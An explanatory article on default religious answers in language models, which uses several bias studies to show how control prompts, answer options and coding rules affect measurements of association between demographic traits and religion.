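# Why a language model may default to "no religion", and how bias studies can test for a default

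## What a default answer is and how it differs from an association

A default answer is the one a language model gives most often when nothing in the prompt bears on the question. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A user who asks one to invent a person and state that person's religion will often get "agnostic" or "unaffiliated" back. In other settings the usual answer is the religion of the majority. Similarly, a user who describes a quarrel with a brother will often get advice that draws on no religious idea, practice or authority, which makes it secular even if it doesn't deny any religious belief. Bias researchers need to know about these defaults because they can look like prejudice about a particular group, and can also hide it.

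Suppose a study finds that a model describes 80% of the members of some group as agnostic. The model may have learned to link that group with irreligion, or it may describe 80% of everybody as agnostic. To find out which, the researchers need an unspecified prompt, meaning a control prompt identical to the test prompt except that it leaves out the identity or trait under study.

Write P(a | u) for the share of replies that give answer a to the unspecified prompt u, and P(a | g) for the share when the prompt names group g. P(a | u) is the default rate of that answer, and the default answer is whichever a has the highest rate. The association between the group and the answer is the change from the default:

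association = P(a | g) − P(a | u)

Here is the invented 80% next to three possible controls.

| "Agnostic", group named | "Agnostic", group left out | Association | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1 |
| 80% | 30% | +50 points | 9.3 |
| 80% | 95% | −15 points | 0.2 |

If the model also answers "agnostic" 80% of the time in the control, where the prompt names no group, the default explains the whole finding. If the control rate is 30%, naming the group has a large effect. If it is 95%, naming the group makes "agnostic" less likely, the opposite of what the study seemed to show.

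The last column needs a word of explanation. The odds of an answer are the share of replies that give it divided by the share that do not, so a rate of 80% means odds of 4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. It is useful because percentage points shrink near the ends of the scale. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the answers to a personality questionnaire and had it invent a matching person. When they altered the answers to push a trait called psychoticism to its maximum, GPT-4o made 94.6% of the people agnostic. With unaltered answers the figure was already 84.7%. So most of the striking number is default, but the remaining ten points amount to an odds ratio of about 3.2. A rise from 45% to 55% is also ten points, and its odds ratio is only 1.5. (The unaltered answers still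 described somebody's personality, so they are a control for the alteration only.)

A model can also have a default without an association. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write profiles of people. The prompts stated a race, signalled one through a name, or left race out as a control. In the prompts with names, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini described 98% to 100% of people as politically liberal for every race, and 100% when race was unstated. These figures show no association between any particular race and liberalism.

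A default that strong can conceal an association. If a model already makes everyone liberal, naming a group that it links with liberalism cannot raise the rate, so only links in the other direction remain visible. For example, gpt-4o-mini's liberal share fell to 82% when the prompt described the person as a Baby Boomer. A model that makes nearly everyone agnostic would hide a link between some group and irreligion in the same way. Small samples also make associations harder to detect. For a rate of 80% in 50 replies, Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%, so the true rates in two conditions that both come out at 80% could still differ by a fair amount. A full test therefore has to repeat and reword its prompts.

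A default can also differ between versions of the same model. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares the labels that models assign when the prompt gives no demographic profile with the labels of human annotators from various groups. Base models generally came closest to the oldest annotators, and most post-trained models to the youngest. Every post-trained model was closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, while gender made almost no difference. The answer to a prompt with no profile is therefore a baseline for comparison, but not necessarily a neutral one.

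### Five replies that studies often merge

Religion adds a difficulty because "no religion" can mean several things. In ordinary use, an atheist does not believe in any god, and an agnostic thinks the matter is unknown or unknowable. A person whose religion is "nothing in particular" may hold neither view. Survey researchers count all three as "unaffiliated". *Religiously unaffiliated population change* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, explains that they classify people by what they call themselves, regardless of what they believe. The category therefore includes many believers. Among unaffiliated US adults, 54% believe in God or a universal spirit. In Pew Research Center's *Religious 'Nones' in America* (2024), 63% of the unaffiliated chose "nothing in particular", 20% agnostic and 17% atheist. Only 29% of the unaffiliated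 rejected the idea of any higher power or spiritual force.

The people who choose these three labels also differ. Atheists and agnostics have more education on average than religious Americans, while people who choose "nothing in particular" tend to have less. Just 2% of atheists and 4% of agnostics are Black. A researcher who looks for a link between race and irreligion can therefore get different results depending on whether they count only atheists and agnostics or everyone without an affiliation.

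Merging the labels can also distort a measurement of a model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) scores how closely models' answers to opinion polls match those of US religious groups, with 1 for a perfect match. For davinci, an early OpenAI base model, the "nothing in particular" group, the largest part of the unaffiliated population, scored 0.789, almost the same as Protestants (0.787) and Catholics (0.792). Atheists scored lower, at 0.759. A single score for "no religion" would hide this difference.

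A reply can also leave religion out, in which case it attributes no belief to anyone. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measures this kind of omission. A reply gets full marks if it mentions a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer, whatever it says about them. "Prayer will not help you" would therefore pass, while a page of kind, practical advice would fail if it didn't mention religion.

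When a study measures how similar two replies are, a reply that doesn't mention religion can look like an atheist's. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) had five small models write a line of dialogue for each of 100 social scenarios, once with no demographic information and again with a persona, an invented identity for the model to speak as. They converted each reply into a list of 768 numbers and measured the cosine distance between the two versions, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. Among Christian, Muslim, Buddhist, Jewish and atheist personas, the atheist persona changed the reply least in four of the five models. Tan and Lee take this as a sign that models default to an atheist persona.

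A weaker reading, that the reply without a persona resembles the atheist's because both leave religion out, fits about as well. In one of Tan and Lee's scenarios, a supervisor has to decide whether a colleague's project is ready for senior management. There is little reason to mention God in that conversation, so the reply without a persona doesn't bring up religion, and an atheist's reply probably doesn't either. A Methodist supervisor might well use the same words, since people seldom state an identity that they expect others to assume. Tan and Lee did not try an agnostic persona or one with no particular religion, and either might have come closer to the reply without a persona.

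"Unknown" and "cannot be determined" are abstentions, because they leave open whether the person has a religion. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) count abstentions separately in *DAIQ*. They gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to infer who had written each one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nearly always guessed, usually that the writer was a White, well-educated man, while GPT-5 nearly always abstained. They did not test religion, but counting abstentions separately matters just as much there. If 100 replies include 60 "unknown", 30 "agnostic" and 10 "Christian", the agnostic share is 30% of all replies but 75% of the replies that name a position. Counting "unknown" as "no religion" would make it look as if the model had called 90% of people irreligious.

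### How many people have no religion

Whether a model over-represents the unaffiliated depends on the population it is compared with. In the United States, they make up 28% of adults, according to Pew Research Center's *National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)*, which ran from January to June 2026. PRRI (2026), an independent research institute, also found 28% in a 2025 sample of 40,000 adults. The share stayed between 28% and 31% in every year from 2020 to 2025, based on adding up the figures in *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025). In 2025, 18% of adults chose "nothing in particular", 6% agnostic and 4% atheist. Another 2% gave no answer, and Pew counts them separately.

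With unaltered questionnaires, Amidei and colleagues found that GPT-4o by default made 84.7% of people agnostic, about fourteen times the share of US adults who call themselves agnostic. It made 0.1% of them atheists, well below the real 4%. Calling this a surplus of atheism would be wrong, and even "a surplus of the unaffiliated" is rather imprecise.

The benchmark depends on the character's age. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*, surveyed 36,908 US adults and found that 29% were religiously unaffiliated overall, but 43% of those aged 18 to 24 and 13% of those aged 74 and over. If a model gives no religion to half of its characters, that share is close to the survey figure for characters in their early twenties but almost four times the figure for characters in their eighties.

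Hackett and colleagues estimate that 24% of the world's population, or 1.9 billion people, had no religious affiliation in 2020. That share is close to the US figure, but about two-thirds of the unaffiliated live in China. By their numbers, roughly one person in ten outside China has no religion. So a default that would be slightly too secular for Americans would be badly wrong for most other countries, though ten countries and territories have an unaffiliated majority.

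### Three yardsticks

Comparing a model's answers about a group with its answers to a prompt that names no group shows whether naming the group changes the answer. Comparing them with its answers about other groups shows whether the model treats people differently by group, which Wang and colleagues call stereotype bias. Comparing them with the real population shows whether the model describes the group accurately, and Wang and colleagues call a gap between the two deviation bias.

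A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. For example, gpt-4o-mini makes almost everyone liberal, whatever their race, so it shows almost no stereotype bias by race but a lot of deviation bias, since many Americans of every race are not liberals.

Comparisons with the unspecified prompt and comparisons with other groups are easy to confuse, but results for command-r-plus, another model in the same study, show why both are useful. When the prompt stated a race, the model made 60% of White people conservative, 16% of Hispanic people, 2% of Asian people and no Black people. With race unstated, the figure was 20%, so two-thirds of the 60-point gap between White and Black people comes from a rise when the prompt mentions a White person, and one-third from a fall when it mentions a Black person. The group figures alone could not have shown this. Wang and colleagues speculate that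 the 20% may be higher than the figure for most groups because the model sometimes takes an unstated race to be White. It can't do so very consistently, or the figure would be nearer 60%.

Some researchers replace the real population with a target they have chosen. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) measures how far a model's guesses about people in various jobs lie from a reference distribution. For race and gender, the reference is an even split. For education, it is official US labour statistics, because jobs require different amounts of schooling. There is a case for both choices. Real figures can reflect past injustice, and Wang and colleagues warn that reproducing them is not necessarily desirable. For religion, however, an even split is a strange target. An even split across the twelve options in Pew's question would make 25% of Americans unaffiliated, which is close to the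 true share, but it would also make one in twelve a Mormon.

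## Profiles written from a name, race or generation

Wang and colleagues also asked the models for a religion in the study that supplied the political figures above. The four models, all from 2024, were Anthropic's claude-3.5-sonnet, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, Meta's llama-3.1-70b and Cohere's command-r-plus. Each model had to write a 200-word description of a person, covering occupation, social class, religion, politics, sexual orientation and appearance, and then list the attributes in a fixed format. The options for religion were Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and unaffiliated.

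The prompts identified the person either by a label, such as "a Hispanic man", or by a first name, such as Juan. For gender, the researchers used the 100 most popular American names for each sex over the past century. For each race and generation, they used five male and five female names. They collected five replies per name, or 500 for each gender and 50 for each race or generation. The label prompts produced 50 replies per group, split evenly between men and women for races and generations.

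The effective sample sizes are smaller than the number of replies. The 50 replies about each race come from only ten names, and if a model always gives the same religion for a given name, the five replies to that name amount to one observation. With ten independent replies, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 80% runs from 49% to 94%, about twice as wide as with 50. The label prompts have a similar problem, because 50 replies to two fixed wordings don't show how the model would respond to a third.

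### The prompt that leaves race out

The "Neutral" row in each table covers people whose race the prompt doesn't state. This is the closest the study comes to an unspecified prompt, so the wording matters, but the methods section doesn't give an example of it, as it does for other rows.

Judging by the results, the neutral prompts were probably close to "a man" and "a woman", perhaps with some extra words. With gender labels, claude-3.5-sonnet made 96% of men homosexual and 100% of women bisexual. In the neutral row it made 46% of people homosexual and 54% bisexual, which is about what an even mix of the two prompts would produce. Llama-3.1-70b made 18% of men and 72% of women Buddhist, and 50% of people in the neutral row. Command-r-plus doesn't fit this pattern. It made 70% of men and 18% of women conservative, so an even mix should be near 44%, but its neutral figure is 20%.

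Here is the most common religion in that row for each model.

| Model | Name prompts | Label prompts |
|---|---|---|
| claude-3.5-sonnet | Unaffiliated, 72% | Unaffiliated, 82% |
| gpt-4o-mini | Christian, 62% | Christian, 78% |
| command-r-plus | Christian, 60% | Christian, 76% |
| llama-3.1-70b | Buddhist, 38% | Buddhist, 50% |

Only one of the four models clearly defaults to no religion. Two default to the American majority religion. The fourth defaults to Buddhism, which is unexpected given the population's religious makeup, although "unaffiliated" is only two points behind in the name prompts.

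With Hispanic names, Claude-3.5-sonnet made 74% of people unaffiliated, but the neutral figure was 72%, so the model's default explains the high share. A study without that control might conclude that the model links Hispanic people with irreligion, because the real unaffiliated share of Hispanic Americans is only about 20%, judging by the paper's effect sizes. With the label "Hispanic", the model made 40% of people unaffiliated, which is still twice the real share. But the neutral figure for that comparison was 82%, so stating that someone is Hispanic made "unaffiliated" much less likely.

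Claude-3.5-sonnet was also the only model that refused any prompts. It refused every label prompt about a White person or a Black man and nearly all of those about Asian women, so its row for Black people covers only women. The tables include refusals when calculating the percentages but not the confidence intervals, so the two don't always match. For Asian people, the table lists 38% unaffiliated with an interval of 54% to 86%. The 38% is 19 out of 50 replies, but only 26 of those replies gave an answer about religion, and 19 out of 26 is 73%.

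### How gpt-4o-mini changes its answer

For gpt-4o-mini, the share of unaffiliated people varies enormously with the prompt. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Person described | Name prompts | Label prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Race unstated | 38% (26–52) | 18% (10–31) |
| White | 4% (1–13) | 0% (0–7) |
| Black | 22% (13–35) | 0% (0–7) |
| Hispanic | 16% (8–29) | 0% (0–7) |
| Asian | 14% (7–26) | 2% (0–11) |
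| Baby Boomer | 12% (6–24) | 0% (0–7) |
| Generation X | 42% (29–56) | 48% (35–61) |
| Millennial | 38% (26–52) | 100% (93–100) |
| Generation Z | 44% (31–58) | 100% (93–100) |
| Generation Alpha | 54% (40–67) | 94% (84–98) |
| Man | 43% (39–48) | 40% (28–54) |
| Woman | 13% (10–16) | 22% (13–35) |

Much of the gap between the two figures for "race unstated" may be noise. If the neutral label prompts really were "a man" and "a woman", the two gender rows contain another 100 replies to the same prompts, and including them raises the rate from 18% to 27%. The 200 popular names average 28%. They carry some religious signals, but they are a much larger sample than the ten neutral names. Both estimates are close to the real US share of 28%, so on this evidence gpt-4o-mini did not overrepresent unaffiliated people when the prompt gave little information about them.

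When the profiles were written from a generation label instead, every Millennial and every member of Generation Z was unaffiliated, and every Baby Boomer was Christian. These associations are very strong whichever control rate is used. They exaggerate a real pattern. The effect sizes imply that the researchers' survey figures were about 35% unaffiliated for Millennials and 17% for Baby Boomers.

With names typical of each generation, the pattern nearly disappears. Millennial names gave 38%, the same as the neutral rate and close to the real share. Only the Baby Boomer names clearly differ from the neutral ones. A study that used only names would find no link between Millennials and irreligion, even though the link is total when the prompts use generation labels. This is probably because a first name is weak evidence of age, whereas the model associates the word "Millennial" with what people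 have written about Millennials as a group.

The figures for Generation Alpha require some caution. Its members were born from 2013 on, so the oldest were about 11 when these models came out. When given the label, gpt-4o-mini made 38% of the characters students but 16% software developers, so at least some of them are imagined adults. It isn't obvious what religion such a character should have.

Race labels lowered the unaffiliated share, whereas labels for young generations raised it. All of the White, Black and Hispanic people in the profiles were Christian, so stating any of these races reduced the unaffiliated share from 18% to zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. A comparison between only these three groups would miss the drop because it would show no difference. The Asian label also removed nearly all the unaffiliated, as 98% of Asian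 people in the profiles were Buddhist.

Wang and colleagues didn't combine race with generation, so it is unclear what religion gpt-4o-mini would give a White Millennial. One of those labels alone always produced a Christian profile, while the other never did.

The gender comparison had the largest samples in the study. In 500 replies for each sex, 43% of people with male names and 13% of those with female names were unaffiliated, an odds ratio of about 5. Claude-3.5-sonnet had a gap in the same direction (91% and 53%), and Command-r-plus had almost none (30% and 29%).

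### Why the "White" names produced Jewish characters

When given names meant to signal a White person, gpt-4o-mini described 80% of people as Jewish in its profiles, and the other three models did so for 72% to 82%. When given the label "White" instead, gpt-4o-mini described no one as Jewish.

The explanation lies in how the researchers chose the names. They took them from an analysis of New York City babies between 2011 and 2016 by Sisense, a data analytics company, which scored each name with an ethnic neutrality index:

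index = 1 − (P²White + P²Hispanic + P²Black + P²Asian)

Each P is the share of babies with that name who belong to the group. If only White parents use a name, its index is 0, and if all four groups use it equally, the index is 0.75. The lowest scores mark the most "ethnically specific" names. With this index, researchers don't have to rely on their own sense of what a White name is. However, the method favours names that only one close-knit community uses. A name like Michael would have a high index because parents of every background use it.

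In New York, the community with such names is largely Orthodox Jewish. The local news site DNAinfo (2015) reported that Leah, Rachel, Esther, Sarah and Chaya were uniquely popular for the daughters of White parents in the city, and listed Moshe among the favourites for their sons. Tablet, a Jewish magazine, attributes much of this to high Orthodox birth rates. The city's data link these names to White parents but not to a religion because, according to JTA's *New Babies, Old Names* (2016), the birth certificate form asks parents for their race but not their religion.

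The "White" row of the name prompts is therefore mostly a test of Jewish names. The occupations support this, since llama-3.1-70b made 24% of the people with White names rabbis and command-r-plus made 16%. The rows for Black and Asian names have a similar problem, because DNAinfo lists Amir among the names that Black parents liked and Muhammad among those that Asian parents preferred. Gpt-4o-mini made 46% of the people with Black names and 30% of those with Asian names Muslim, but none of the people labeled Black or Asian.

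The share of unaffiliated characters fell from 38% for neutral names to 4% for White ones. This is probably because a name such as Chaya indicates the character's religion, leaving little room for a default, rather than because the model strongly links White people with religion. To test the effect of race, a study would need names that suggest different races but carry the same religious signal. Such names are hard to find because the histories of names and religions are so closely linked. Researchers could at least ask the model what religion each name suggests before using it.

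### What the two scores measure

Wang and colleagues summarise each model with a score for stereotype bias and one for deviation bias. The stereotype score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P and Q be the shares of each answer in two groups, and M the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two groups is 0 if they get each answer equally often and 1 if they have no answer in common. The researchers find the largest divergence between any two genders, any two races (counting "Neutral" as a race) and any two generations, then average the three.

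The deviation score compares the model's answers for each group with US survey data. For every group and every possible answer, a binomial test checks whether the model's rate differs from the survey rate by more than chance would explain. The score is the share of tests that are significant at the 0.05 level.

These are the scores of gpt-4o-mini.

| Attribute and prompt | Stereotype score | Deviation score |
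|---|---|---|
| Politics, names | 0.007 | 0.889 |
| Politics, labels | 0.039 | 0.889 |
| Religion, names | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| Religion, labels | 0.687 | 0.292 |

In the name prompts, gpt-4o-mini described all but one of the 1,000 people in the two gender rows as liberal, so the stereotype score for politics is almost zero and the deviation score is close to the maximum. Of the 36 tests, 32 were significant. Three of the other four concern Generation Alpha, for whom the researchers had no political data, so those tests could not have been significant. The last concerns Black conservatives, who are so rare in the reference data (about 3%) that a rate of zero is not significantly different.

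The model's answers about religion vary a good deal between groups, giving a stereotype score of 0.352. Based on the published percentages, the largest divergence is about 0.10 for gender, 0.16 for generation and 0.80 for race. The 0.80 is the difference between White names and neutral names, so three-quarters of the score comes from the Jewish names. Without the White names, the score would be about 0.19.

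The low deviation score for religion is also misleading, because small religions are hard to test with 50 replies. About 2% of Americans in the reference data are Jewish, so a fair model would produce about one Jewish character in 50 replies, and the test can't detect a model that produces none. With 500 replies, the same omission is highly significant. The two gender rows, which have 500 replies each in the name prompts, make up 12 of the 72 tests but account for 10 of the 25 significant results.

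This explains why the deviation score is lower for the label prompts, even though gpt-4o-mini made every Millennial unaffiliated and nearly every Asian person Buddhist in response to them. The gender groups had only 50 replies to the label prompts, and their significant results fell from ten to one. In all the other rows together, the number of significant results rose from 15 to 20. The score also ignores the size of an error, so a Millennial rate of 100% counts the same as one that is barely significant.

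Whether a result counts as a deviation also depends on the reference figure. In the neutral row of the name prompts, 38% unaffiliated is a significant deviation because the researchers compared it with about 25%. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper about which population targets to use for invented people, gives 29.7% for the United States. Compared with that figure, the model's 38% (19 people out of 50) would not be significant. The paper's target is 39.6% for England and Wales, almost the same as the model's rate, and 3.1% for South Africa. The effect sizes also imply that Wang and colleagues took Asian Americans to be about 1% Buddhist and 6% Jewish, and these two figures are probably swapped. This makes little difference to the scores but inflates the effect size for Asian Buddhists.

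An earlier version of the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and reported a stereotype score of 9.157 for religion in the same name prompts. That measure has no upper limit and becomes very large when one group gets an answer that another never gets, which happens constantly with religion. The score of 0.352 is a better summary, but readers cannot tell from either number which answer changed or for whom.

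### How options and coding rules can create a default

The prompt required a religion in both the description and the list, where the entry had to be a single word and "unknown" wasn't an option. A model that would normally have left religion out had to pick one of six options, and "unaffiliated" is the closest to leaving it out. So some of the unaffiliated characters may be people whose religion the model would not otherwise have mentioned.

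"Unaffiliated" was also the only option for an atheist, an agnostic or a person with no particular religion. A Sikh or a Taoist had no matching option. Models sometimes gave answers that were not on the list, and the researchers converted these to the nearest option, so that "Catholic" became "Christian". When a reply contained more than one religious description, they coded it as unaffiliated. This rule is reasonable for their example, "Unaffiliated [Buddhist/Taoist leanings]", but as stated it would also code a character who is both Jewish and Buddhist as unaffiliated.

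They applied the same idea to politics, coding mixed answers as "neutral". That can't have changed the political results much, since gpt-4o-mini's answers were hardly ever coded as neutral. The effect on the religion results could be negligible or substantial, because the paper doesn't report how many replies the rule changed. Results for groups with mixed traditions are the most likely to be distorted. For example, if a model often describes Asian characters as partly Buddhist and partly secular, the rule would produce an apparent link between Asian people and irreligion.

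The list of options can also push answers away from "unaffiliated". Llama-3.1-70b made half of the people in the neutral label prompts Buddhist, though Buddhists are about 1% of Americans. Listing Buddhism as an equal option alongside Christianity may well encourage this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the options may have made some answers more salient, and suggest that future studies leave the options out. The order of the options may also matter, a problem associated with multiple-choice tests.

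A fairly simple test could show how much of each default comes from the format. It would run the neutral prompt with the list, without it, and with "not stated" as a seventh option, and keep the original wording of every reply. If claude-3.5-sonnet's 82% fell to 30% once it could answer "not stated", the default would mostly come from the format. If it stayed at 82%, the model would be describing people without a religion. The 200-word descriptions could help too, since a character who takes comfort in a church community is different from one whose religion is only a one-word entry. The researchers checked that the listed attributes appeared in the descriptions, but they didn't analyse how the descriptions presented religion.

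### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the models of 2026. This year's paper by Amidei and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and claude-3.5-sonnet. The closest test of newer ones is StereoTales, from the AI testing company Giskard. *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation* (Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, 2026) describes the test, in which 23 leading models wrote more than 650,000 stories in ten languages and Giskard looked for statistical associations between the characters' demographic traits. It found over 1,500 significant ones, many of them common to all the models, so newer models still associate demographic traits when they invent characters. But this count doesn't show whether they still have a default religion, because a model that made every character unaffiliated would add no associations with religion.

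Wang and colleagues expect their results to become outdated. They note that developers often train new models on the output of older ones, which could preserve or strengthen these patterns, while broader training data could weaken them. Even in 2024, four models given the same prompts had three different default religions among them, so there is little basis for guessing the default of an untested model.

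## Personas built from personality questionnaires

Amidei and colleagues gave models prompts that each contained someone's answers to 24 yes-or-no questions about personality, such as whether they are talkative or have ever cheated at a game. The prompts didn't include the person's name, race or generation. The model had to write a realistic biography of that person and fill in a form with their age, gender, race, religious belief, politics and a few other details.

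None of the questions mentions religion, so whatever a model entered under "religious belief" came either from a default or from something it inferred from the answers. Altering the answers helps to show which. In the base condition, each of five models received 826 completed questionnaires unaltered. In a second condition, the researchers changed only the answers that measure neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, so that everyone had the highest possible score. In a third, they did the same for psychoticism. They ran the base condition ten times and each altered condition five times, so each model wrote 8,260 personas in the first and 4,130 in each of the others.

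In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, rather than people, fill in the questionnaires. The model invented 826 Spanish university students with the same mix of ages and sexes as a real sample, then answered the questions as each one.

### What psychoticism means here

Ferreira and colleagues describe psychoticism in this questionnaire as impulsiveness and difficulty in accepting and following rules. It has little to do with psychosis. Six of the 24 questions measure it, so scores run from 0 to 6. Someone who scores 6 wouldn't worry about debt or mistakes in their work, and would take drugs that might have strange or dangerous effects. They would rather go their own way than act by the rules, and they don't think it is better to follow society's rules. They think marriage is old-fashioned and that society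 should do away with it.

The simulated students averaged 0.85 out of 6 on psychoticism, so raising them to the maximum meant changing about five of the six answers. They averaged 3.08 on neuroticism, so raising that to 6 took only about three changes. The psychoticism condition therefore alters the personas more, apart from any effect of what the questions are about.

The question about marriage may matter most for religion, because many religions treat marriage as sacred and a model could reasonably guess that someone who wants to abolish it isn't devout. One of GPT-4o's sample biographies describes a high-psychoticism persona who finds marriage outdated, so the model did use the answer. But the researchers changed all six answers together, so their results can't show how much of any shift comes from the marriage answer. Changing one answer at a time would test this.

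### Which answers moved

The table gives the percentage of personas with each religious belief.

| Model | Condition | Christian | Agnostic | Atheist | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3.5-sonnet | Base | 0.07 | 99.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Maximum neuroticism | 0.05 | 99.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Maximum psychoticism | 0.00 | 99.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | Base | 3.83 | 91.06 | 3.66 | 1.45 |
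| | Maximum neuroticism | 4.72 | 90.68 | 2.90 | 1.69 |
| | Maximum psychoticism | 0.46 | 93.63 | 5.25 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Base | 12.86 | 84.74 | 0.12 | 2.28 |
| | Maximum neuroticism | 11.62 | 84.29 | 0.00 | 4.09 |
| | Maximum psychoticism | 0.00 | 94.60 | 4.02 | 1.38 |
| llama-3.1-70b | Base | 61.16 | 36.85 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| | Maximum neuroticism | 61.72 | 37.38 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| | Maximum psychoticism | 0.00 | 20.15 | 79.85 | 0.00 |
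| llama-3.2-3b | Base | 76.27 | 23.24 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| | Maximum neuroticism | 72.64 | 26.51 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| | Maximum psychoticism | 11.45 | 67.75 | 20.80 | 0.00 |

Claude-3.5-sonnet made practically every persona agnostic in all three conditions, and GPT-3.5 made more than nine in ten agnostic, so these defaults hardly change. Neuroticism made little difference in any model. The largest change was a drop of 3.6 percentage points in the share of llama-3.2-3b's personas who were Christian.

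Psychoticism had a very large effect on the religion of llama-3.1-70b's personas. In the base condition, 61% were Christian and 1.89% were atheists. With psychoticism at its maximum, none of the 4,130 personas was Christian and 79.85% were atheists. The odds of "atheist" rose from 0.019 to 3.96, an odds ratio of about 206. The odds ratio for "agnostic" in GPT-4o was only about 3.2.

In llama-3.1-70b, the combined share of atheists and agnostics rose from 39% to 100% as psychoticism increased, but the share of agnostics alone fell from 37% to 20%. A researcher who recorded only agnostics might wrongly conclude that psychoticism makes this model's personas more religious. Llama-3.2-3b, a smaller model from the same developer, also lost most of its Christian personas, but more of them became agnostic than atheist. The questionnaires were identical, so the difference must come from the models.

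The defaults in this table also differ from those in Wang and colleagues' profiles, where llama-3.1-70b made 38% to 50% of people Buddhist when the prompt left race out. In this table, the same model made 61% of personas Christian, and all the religions under "Other" come to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues offered a list of religions that included Buddhism, whereas this form left the entry open. This difference makes it more likely that the list led the model to choose Buddhism, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

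The form may also favour the word "agnostic", because it asks for a religious belief and "unaffiliated" or "nothing in particular" would be an odd answer. A model giving a non-committal answer might choose "agnostic" only because it names a position on belief. The researchers sorted the free-text answers into the four categories in the table, but their list of equivalent terms doesn't cover "none", "spiritual" or "unspecified". Such answers were probably rare for religion, since a separate category for unspecified answers about sexual orientation never exceeded 0.24%.

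### When a default leaves no room for an association

One of claude-3.5-sonnet's sample personas is Sarah Thompson, an accountant in Minneapolis with Irish-American roots. She holds traditional values, believes in marriage and has fairly conservative views on family life. The model made her agnostic, as it did nearly every other persona, although a human writer might well have made her Catholic.

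The altered answers changed the model's personas, except for their religion. When psychoticism was at its maximum, the share of centrists fell from 91% to zero and the share of non-binary people rose from 3% to 97%. When the models answered the questionnaire again in the role of their personas, the high-psychoticism personas of claude-3.5-sonnet scored 5.51 out of 6, the highest of any model.

Claude-3.5-sonnet may associate psychoticism with irreligion even though its results don't show it. When 99.9% of personas are already agnostic, the share can rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, however strong the association is. Suppose psychoticism multiplied the odds of "agnostic" by 3.2, as it did in GPT-4o. In a model that starts at 37%, the share would rise to 65%, but in claude-3.5-sonnet it would rise only from 99.90% to 99.97%. Among 4,130 personas, that is the difference between about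 four who aren't agnostic and about one, which chance could easily produce.

The share could still have fallen, so the flat line rules out a strong link between psychoticism and Christianity in this model. It also rules out a strong shift from agnosticism to atheism like the one in llama-3.1-70b, but not a link between psychoticism and agnosticism.

Judging by the percentages, claude-3.5-sonnet wrote eight personas in the base condition who weren't agnostic, including six Christians and no atheists. With maximum psychoticism, it again wrote eight who weren't agnostic, and all of them were atheists. The other models shifted in the same direction, but eight personas in each condition are too few to support much of a conclusion.

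GPT-3.5 more clearly has both a strong default and an association. Its Christian share fell by a factor of about eight, from 3.8% to 0.5%, but the association is hard to see in its agnostic share, which rose by only 2.6 points (an odds ratio of 1.4). The association may be stronger than it appears from these figures. GPT-3.5's high-psychoticism personas scored only 3.12 when they retook the questionnaire, so the model seems to have considerably softened the rule-breaking answers.

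Statistical significance doesn't help much in deciding whether a line is flat. The 2.6-point rise in GPT-3.5 is significant at the 0.001 level because the model gives nearly the same shares on every run. The test shows that the rise is unlikely to be random variation between runs, but not that it is large. The researchers also used only one prompt wording, so the rise might not appear with another.

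### Does the shift match research on people?

Amidei and colleagues note that the fall in Christianity in the two Llama models is consistent with research finding that people with high psychoticism scores are less religious. *Religion, Spirituality, and Health*, a review of the research, supports the direction of this relationship. In 84% of its 19 studies of psychoticism and religiousness, people with higher psychoticism were significantly less religious, and no study found the reverse. *Why are women more religious than men?*, a study of 1,682 students in Wales, found that psychoticism was the strongest predictor of how religious a student was. The small effect of neuroticism also fits the research on people, because most of the review's 54 studies on that trait found no clear relationship.

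The size of the shift is a separate question, because the human study that Amidei and colleagues cite for comparison found only a weak link between psychoticism and religiosity. In that study, *Personality and religious orientation*, Francis (2010) surveyed 517 students in Wales. Psychoticism correlated at −0.13 with intrinsic religiosity, which treats faith as an end in itself, and at −0.16 with extrinsic religiosity, which uses religion for comfort or social support. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and values this small mean that psychoticism accounts for about 2% of the differences in religiosity between students.

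By a rough calculation, a link of this size would reduce the share of Christian personas much less than the models did. Among the real Spanish students whom Ferreira and colleagues used for comparison, psychoticism scores had a standard deviation of 1.20. Raising the average from 0.85 to 6 is therefore a shift of 4.3 standard deviations, and multiplying that by the correlations gives a fall in religiosity of about 0.6 standard deviations. If religiosity follows a bell curve and the most religious 61% of people are Christian, this fall would leave between 35% and 38% Christian, whereas llama-3.1-70b left none. For llama-3.2-3b, the same calculation gives a fall from 76% to a little over half, but the actual share was 11%.

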